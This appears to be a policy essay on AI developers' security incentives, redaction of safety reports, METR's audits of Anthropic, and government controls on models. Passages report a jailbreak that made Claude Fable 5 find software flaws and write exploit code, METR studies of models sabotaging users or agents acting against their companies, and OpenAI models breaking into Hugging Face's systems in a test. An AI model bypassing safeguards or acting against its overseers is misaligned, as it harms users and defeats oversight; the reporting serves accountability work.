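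Their comparison with other industries provides more concrete evidence. For years, an industry body maintained voluntary reliability and security standards for the American electric grid, and some companies didn't fully follow them. The body asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The payment card industry, by contrast, wrote and enforced its own security standards after widespread fraud. This may be because fraud cost the card industry money, while a blackout mostly hurts the people who lose power. If so, theft of an ordinary coding model is more like card fraud, and theft of a model that could help make weapons is more like a blackout.

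The evidence about AI companies is thinner. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, but few of them worked at AI developers at the time. The officials and industry groups who set up the older rules believed that the market had failed, but their belief isn't a measurement of how much firms would have spent on security without those rules.

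The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank in Washington, made a similar argument in its submission to the US government's AI Action Plan. It called the lack of protection against state-backed thieves a "clear market failure". It argued that American companies are racing to build better models, and one that spent enough to keep out China's best hackers would risk falling behind. The submission doesn't estimate how much developers spend on security or how much they should. The harm it describes is also partly a loss of national advantage, since the institute worries that adversaries will steal American models and use them against the United States.

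The institute proposes making good security profitable. The government would help companies build data centres and power plants faster, and in return they would have to meet security requirements. In the earlier example, help worth slightly more than $40 million a year would be enough to change the firm's decision.

The two sides disagree less if they specify the attacker. Ladish thought in 2024 that existing incentives might be enough for companies to reach SL3, and perhaps for some to reach SL4, but not SL5. Ladish's rough guess was that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any firm that paid for it at a disadvantage. But a firm's failure to reach SL5 wouldn't prove that it lacked the incentive. The US government, for example, had strong reasons to protect the designs of its F-35 fighter, which had cost more than $50 billion to develop, but China stole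 many of them anyway.

### Anthropic narrows its standard

A firm's conduct may show more than its arguments about incentives. Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because it publishes a record of changes to its safety policy. Its choices may not be typical, since it has promised more than many of its competitors have.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective May 14, kept the company's promise not to go ahead without adequate protections but narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The threats excluded from the standard had already included highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and they now included all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard.

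Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It saw the main danger at this level as large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that worked on almost any question was a more likely cause than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. But one such employee could give everyone a model without safeguards by posting the weights online, so the argument depends on that being very unlikely.

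The timing shows that a developer can lower its own standard just before having to meet it. If Anthropic had fallen short of the old standard, it would have had to hold back Claude Opus 4 or break its promise. A firm facing that choice has a strong incentive to reconsider the standard, even if its reasons for the change are sincere.

A company can narrow its promise without removing any protections, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic's security became weaker. It also doesn't show that the motive was to save money. Anthropic would still have a commercial reason to watch its employees, as Google learned from the Ding case.

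### SL4 becomes a recommendation

Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 recommended security at roughly SL4 for the industry but did not include it in the company's own plans. According to GovAI, some of the policy's recommendations for the industry had been unilateral commitments in the old version.

Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", meaning that each company has reason to do less on its own than all of them would want together. It says that careful developers haven't yet lost ground by stopping alone, but that such a loss is likely enough to prepare for. It also admits that its safety goals can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic argues that Anthropic had presented its earlier policy as unconditional and that making it depend on competitors was a massive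 change.

A company that believes SL4 security will be necessary has declined to promise it unless others do the same. This is the best evidence of the three that commercial incentives aren't enough to make companies fund SL4, and it is what Mitch and colleagues and the Institute for Progress would expect.

But Anthropic may also have held back because nobody was sure how to reach SL4 while serving millions of customers. A company could also exaggerate the problem to get rules that bind its competitors, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic published, does call for security requirements on all frontier developers. The change doesn't mean Anthropic stopped improving its security. It promised a significant effort to match any competitor that found much better protection at a cost Anthropic could match, though it wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so.

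### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly to give the company time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it follows human intentions and values (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

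Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had accepted "costly delays" to commercial releases and its own use of new models.

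So a developer will sometimes give up time for security without a law or an incident to force it. Anthropic's policy didn't commit it to delay in every such case, so a firm can also do more than it has promised. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which fits the view that caution is good for business. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend.

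The sacrifice may have been smaller than it sounds. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the weights would be, and six more weeks of security work could help considerably.

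Outsiders can't be sure how much of the delay was a real change of plan. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was moving on to later training stages as usual. Another replied that if the company had misled the public so openly, an employee would probably say so.

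Even if Anthropic delayed its next model until it could secure it, outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so to protect the public or its trade secrets. The model's weights would probably be its most valuable commercial asset, so a company that cared only about rivals might also wait until it could protect them. Amodei doesn't think voluntary delays are enough, and wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that lack adequate safety and security. If such a rule applied to all the leading American developers, a careful company would lose less by waiting, because its American rivals couldn't use the time to overtake it with a poorly protected model.

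## Telling safety secrecy from commercial secrecy in what firms withhold

Outsiders also have trouble telling why a firm withholds information. Suppose a developer publishes a safety report with one paragraph blacked out. Readers can't tell from the redaction whether the firm's stated reason is the real one. The paragraph might describe a cheap new way of testing models, which the firm wants to keep from rivals but says it removed for public safety. Or it might admit that the firm tested a model on only twelve questions, a fact the firm calls a trade secret.

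Firms often sincerely have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding information. A useful test is whether the firm would still withhold the information if one of those reasons disappeared. If it would, that reason doesn't change the decision, even if the firm mentions it often.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding the original no longer achieved much.

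OpenAI was still a nonprofit that February, with no product to sell, and it set up its for-profit arm only the next month. Holding the model back didn't obviously protect any revenue, though some researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI was already selling access to its models when it published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023. The report gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI justified these omissions together by citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, so readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which item. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

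### What the law lets firms remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

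New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text closely follows California's law, including the grounds on which firms may redact information and their duties to justify each redaction and keep the unredacted original.

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, criticised both bills, and similar ones in Michigan and Illinois, before any of them became law. The bills let a developer redact anything it considered a trade secret and included no procedure for verifying or contesting the claim. They required a justification but set no standard for a sufficient one. Trade secrets can include almost anything, even the fact that a firm is working on a particular ability. If rivals could copy a new testing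 method after reading one sentence about it, a firm might lawfully redact the whole method from its safety framework.

SB 53 as enacted still has no procedure for contesting a redaction, but some checks exist. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The firm must also keep the unredacted original, so investigators could compare it with the firm's justification for the redaction. But someone would first have to suspect that the justification was wrong, and the published version may give them no reason to.

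Hattingh proposes two changes. First, firms could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though they could still withhold it for safety reasons. Second, firms would send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the firm's side. The first change would be risky without the second, because firms that could no longer claim trade secrecy would be tempted to cite safety instead.

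There is also a constitutional reason to make these changes early. American courts treat trade secrets as property, so a government that forces a firm to reveal them may have to compensate it. Compensation depends largely on whether the firm had good reason to expect secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not data it submitted after the promise had ended. Hattingh worries that a blanket exemption now will help AI developers argue later that they always expected to keep such information secret.

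### The case for the exemption

Developers say they can be accountable without publishing everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions.

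Publishing too much is also harder to undo than withholding too much. And a firm decides how much detail to write. If the law required it to publish every word, it could write a vaguer report with nothing to redact, and then employees and auditors would learn less too.

These are good arguments for showing some information only to people who have promised to keep it confidential, but they don't explain why nobody should check what the firm removes. The European Union's Code of Practice tries to allow checking while keeping the information secret. Developers that sign it send a detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

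### Anthropic's rules for redaction

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its policy gives four main reasons for removing material:

- to comply with the law or with contracts
- to protect intellectual property, including training methods and other confidential business information
- to keep the public safe from people who could exploit the information
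- to protect individuals' privacy

The last three match the commercial, hazard and privacy rankings, so a firm that already labels its assets by reason could put the label on each redaction. Anthropic promises only to disclose every redaction. It aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general.

The policy requires outside review of a report only if it covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions leave readers of the public version unable to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or its oversight bodies decide whether the redactions go that far, but they may find it hard to deny when it's true, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time.

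Reviewers see almost everything, because Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it would lose the legal right to keep confidential by sharing. Under the policy's explicit terms, it may not withhold something just because it is sensitive or might leak. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They comment publicly on the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them, on whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and on whether any redactions bear on the reviewers' disagreements with the report.

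### METR's reviews before November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried this kind of review several times, starting with a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the work of the people using them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes fairly small redactions, each marked where it occurred, on matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercial information. METR, which had read the unredacted report, agreed that the missing text fell into those categories and thought the balance reasonable.

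METR did ask for one improvement. Part of the argument depended on Anthropic having ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models, but the public version omitted the evidence for this. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. Readers still didn't learn the figure, but they now knew what kind of evidence existed and that an outsider had seen it.

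In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak. Anthropic let the reviewers read five passages missing from the public version, according to the full review (METR, 2026).

Another review shows that access can uncover mistakes as well as secrets. METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR accepted the claim on other evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The non-public evidence listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes details of how Anthropic followed up with the people it surveyed. Someone with only the published summary probably could not have noticed such a mistake.

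Redactions don't always remove information that matters to a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines how AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies' interests. Except where the report says otherwise, the four companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

A company's power to redact can also matter when the company doesn't use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or blocked its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company did block a review, the public might never learn that it existed.

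### November 2026

METR next set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29 Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence it could publish.

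METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

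Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the main public evidence is an index that combines many tests, which gave a figure of 1.9 times. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only the public evidence could therefore believe that progress had barely accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled.

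METR had seen the hidden evidence and still wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Seeing it evidently made the team more confident that the acceleration was real, but left them unsure exactly how large it was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. METR reports that it saw no bottleneck that would do so. If METR is wrong, outsiders will find it hard to say why without that analysis.

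In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. The number matters because a doubling in the pace of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

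Admitting this doubt probably wouldn't have helped a rival train a model or a criminal misuse one. Anthropic may simply have summarised its estimate too confidently. It also let METR publish the discrepancy, which a company determined to hide it probably wouldn't have done.

### One reason with two meanings

Anthropic's explanation for the November redactions could come from a firm that cared only about safety or only about its commercial lead. If a rival learns how Anthropic made its research faster, Anthropic loses part of its lead. The rival may also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, possibly with weaker safeguards, and everyone else gets less time to prepare.

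Anthropic doesn't try to separate safety reasons for secrecy from commercial ones. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

A firm that thinks faster AI research is dangerous should also worry about speeding up its own. Anthropic has called for a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and has delayed its next model, but it still uses the methods it won't describe. This is consistent if it believes it will use them more carefully than others would, though rivals could say the same about themselves.

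### Three tests

A reader can learn more about a firm's real reason for secrecy by asking how the firm would treat the information in other circumstances.

| Question | To prevent harm | To keep a lead | To hide a failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the firm show it to a regulator under seal, meaning on condition that the regulator keeps it confidential? | Yes, if the regulator can store it safely | Yes, if the regulator won't pass it to rivals | No |
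| Would it tell a rival bound to the same safety rules? | Usually | No | No |
| Does the secrecy end when the hazard does? | Yes | Only if rivals no longer want the information | No |

The regulator question helps find hidden failings but can't separate safety secrecy from commercial secrecy, because a firm with either motive could agree to sealed disclosure. The other two questions can separate them. Judged by when the secrecy ended, OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 looks like a safety measure, since it released the model after finding little misuse. Its secrecy about GPT-4 looks less like one, since it still hadn't published the model's size or training method when it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, although better models were by then free to download.

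Anthropic showed the redacted evidence to METR, which was free to publish an unwelcome conclusion and did. That is an encouraging sign that Anthropic would show the evidence to a regulator under seal, but not a conclusive one, because METR isn't a regulator and can't order Anthropic to do anything.

A British House of Commons committee has since asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on December 4 because the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

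Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That criticism is hasty, because keeping dangerous methods from careless developers can also serve public safety. But Byrne is right that the reasons against publication don't count against confidential disclosure.

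Anthropic's answer will be better evidence of its motives than its first refusal, which didn't address confidential access. It could refuse again for an innocent reason if it doubted that a group of politicians could keep the report safe. In that case, it could offer to let the committee's advisers read the report at its offices, or propose that the UK's AI Security Institute, with which it already works, read it and brief the committee. If it refused every such arrangement, safety would be a much less convincing explanation.

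One test of a firm's motive is whether it would share what it withholds with a rival bound by the same rules. Nobody can observe this yet, because no rules bind all the leading developers to a common pace or common safeguards, but Anthropic's policy already accepts the principle for model weights. If the company would still keep its research methods from a rival that had accepted the same limit on its pace of development, its reason would be mainly commercial.

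A firm's failure to share information with competitors today is weaker evidence of a commercial motive. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that giving competitors detailed information privately is very difficult, both socially and legally. A firm might want to warn a rival's safety team but not do so because its lawyers advise against it.

**Does the secrecy end when the hazard does?** This question helps separate safety reasons from commercial ones for the weights of a retired model, which can stay dangerous long after they stop earning money. It works badly for methods that speed up research, because both reasons for secrecy end once other developers have found the method independently and publishing it no longer gives them a head start. The question is still useful for the figures in METR's report. Anthropic could say now what would make it release them,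 such as a rival publishing similar figures. If that happened and Anthropic still withheld the figures in the report, it would need a new reason for doing so.

### What an auditor can settle

An auditor who has read the original can settle several factual questions that other readers can't:

- Does the missing text fit the reason the firm gave for removing it?
- Does the public version describe the private one fairly?
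- Do the firm's conclusions depend on what it removed?
- Does the hidden evidence make those conclusions stronger or weaker?

METR has answered versions of the first three questions in its reviews, and an auditor can often answer the fourth without revealing any details. The auditor could also sort the redactions by who would gain from reading them. Suppose a firm removes forty passages, and the auditor finds that three would help only attackers, thirty only rivals, and seven both. Readers would then know that the secrecy was mostly commercial, even if the firm had mentioned only safety.

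When a redacted passage would help both attackers and rivals, an auditor can confirm that both reasons for withholding it are valid but can't tell which one the firm acted on. The auditor can give an opinion on whether the firm balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, but another auditor could reasonably disagree.

Auditing also requires outsiders to trust the auditor's judgement. According to Brinsa, METR itself thought the November redactions made readers rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argues that outside scientists should be able to form their own views from published evidence, trusting evaluators only not to lie. Publication would also help people tell good evaluators from lenient ones and let developers copy each other's safety practices. These benefits are largest for evidence about safeguards and smallest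 for training methods, so a firm could publish the safeguard evidence first.

Sharing secrets with auditors also creates some risk of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could reduce the risk by letting auditors read the most sensitive material only on the developer's own machines. This would give the developer more control over what auditors see, so auditors should be free to report any request it refuses.

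Using more than one auditor would reduce reliance on any single group's judgement. METR's team disagreed about how fast Anthropic was accelerating, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a second team read the same material without knowing METR's answer and reached a similar estimate, the public would have more reason to believe it, and Anthropic would not have to reveal any more to its rivals.

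## Categories governments have already imposed on AI models

Developers chose the labels discussed so far, even where an auditor checked them. Governments also sort AI models into categories, which a firm may have to follow even if it disagrees.

| Measure | What it covers | Who decides | What the firm must do | Interest it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule of January 2025 (not enforced) | Weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | Get a licence before sending the weights abroad | Both |
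| Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Director of the National Security Agency | Nothing by law, but it can offer the government early access | Both |
| US export directive of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | Get a licence before letting any foreign national use them | Both |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The Act's threshold and the European Commission | Test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Mainly public safety |

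"Both" here means public safety and national advantage, which is keeping the country's own industry and military ahead. One way to tell them apart is by whom a rule excludes. A public safety rule should keep a dangerous model from anyone likely to misuse it, including the country's own citizens, while a rule for national advantage keeps it from foreigners, including harmless ones.

The two interests also differ when a restriction causes a country's companies to lose foreign customers. That loss is a reason to lift a rule meant to protect national advantage, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

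### The 2025 export rule

The earliest of these American categories applied to weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added ECCN 4E091 to the list of items that may need an export licence. This entry covers the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning.

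The bureau used computing power as a rough substitute for ability. This lets developers know before training whether the rule will apply, because they set their computing budgets in advance. But at the recent rate of algorithmic progress, a developer could match the ability of a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the operations, well below the threshold.

Under the rule, a developer would need a licence to send covered weights to any country. The bureau would normally grant one for 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, and refuse one for any other country. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those allies would not have to apply in many cases if they met security conditions. The rule would also apply to models that foreign companies train on chips made with American technology.

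The American rule exempts published weights and open models that someone has trained further, up to a limit. It also exempts any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody who wanted to do harm would need to steal it. Europe's Code of Practice has a similar exemption, but the American rule also specifies how to compare the models, using a combination of widely used benchmarks. It could therefore exempt a retired model that scores lower overall but is still unusually good at virology.

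The bureau gave reasons of both kinds. It warned that a terrorist group that got hold of the weights could permanently use all of the model's capabilities, and it cited the statement in the 2018 export control law that national security requires American leadership in technology. The rule's design fits national advantage a little better. It places no new limits on foreigners who use a model over the internet, and it doesn't regulate how an American company protects weights at home. Keeping dangerous weights on a badly secured server in Ohio, for example, is not an export. But the design may only reflect the bureau's powers, since its job is to control exports.

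Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, quotes the department as calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and saying it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. The previous administration had also cited American leadership when it made the rule.

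GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect because the department hadn't taken the steps needed to repeal it. A developer can't rely on that policy lasting, so it makes sense to record how much computing power went into each model and which countries hold copies of the weights.

### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies.

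The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days of government access, according to Tom's Hardware. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

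The order aims to improve public safety by getting defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also seeks national advantage, promising to protect American intellectual property from adversaries and referring to "global AI dominance". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

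Officials presented the finished framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on August 4, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, without clearly defining "state of the art". This definition may be broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. In September, Axios reported that companies hadn't been allowed to scan or photograph the document, so they were essentially working from memory. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, although OpenAI's models had by then broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

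The framework leaves out open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that a voluntary scheme was never going to work for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

That explains why the framework doesn't cover Chinese companies, but it is a weaker reason to exclude American ones. A government that can review a model only before release should care most about open weights, because nobody can take them back. The exemption may not serve national advantage either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that many of the best open models are Chinese, and other critics thought the exemption could help those models. Officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending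 the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few vetted Project Glasswing partners could use it, for cyberdefence. Anthropic had therefore judged for itself which safeguards the model needed for each group of users.

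Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government heard about their report and acted within three days of the launch.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter told the company to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail.

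Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, including organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems.

Anthropic obeyed the government but disagreed with it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak let attackers do almost nothing they couldn't already do. Anthropic also warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

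Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it by running the same tests. The government hasn't published its evidence. Officials might have accepted that this jailbreak was minor and still worried about the next one, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath and outsiders had gotten past one safeguard within days. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

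The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Another letter on June 30 removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

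By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

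The order seems motivated by public safety, because the worry began with a jailbreak that might help attackers, but its terms fit national advantage better. They would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, to organisations the government had approved. That could serve either interest, because these organisations were American and were also vetted defenders.

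### Was access to a model an export?

The legal basis for the order was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence services. That rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the department applied it to foreigners from every country.

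The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The 2025 rule had likewise restricted weights but not internet access to models. It had also exempted foreign employees of American companies, whom the June order specifically included.

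The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that users could copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay questions whether this is enough. Under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers.

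This dispute affects how a firm should classify its models. If only weights count as exports, the firm needs to know where its copies are. If access counts too, it also needs to know the nationality of everyone who uses the model, including its own researchers.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners it had identified to officials. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Sam Altman calling the change "bad news" and cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

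OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026). It still accepted the limits as the best way to reach a wider release. The request came two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI could easily imagine what might happen if it refused.

Both developers had decided that their safeguards were good enough for the public, but the government overruled them for a few weeks. Even a sensible hazard label from a firm may not determine who can use the model. It would help to record any government restriction separately from the firm's own labels, with its exact scope, the official responsible and what would end it. The firm could then drop the restriction when the government does, without changing its own view of the danger.

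A firm might also prepare to cut off only some users. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans if it had known which users they were. But finding out would require collecting passports or similar documents from a very large number of people, and those records would be at the top of the privacy ranking. For most consumer services, it may be wiser to verify only business customers and accept that a nationality rule would cut off all other users.

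### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that its model will meet it, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, based on published criteria such as how many people use them.

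The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. The Act doesn't say how much security is adequate, but signatories to the Code of Practice accept more detailed commitments, which can continue after a model is retired.

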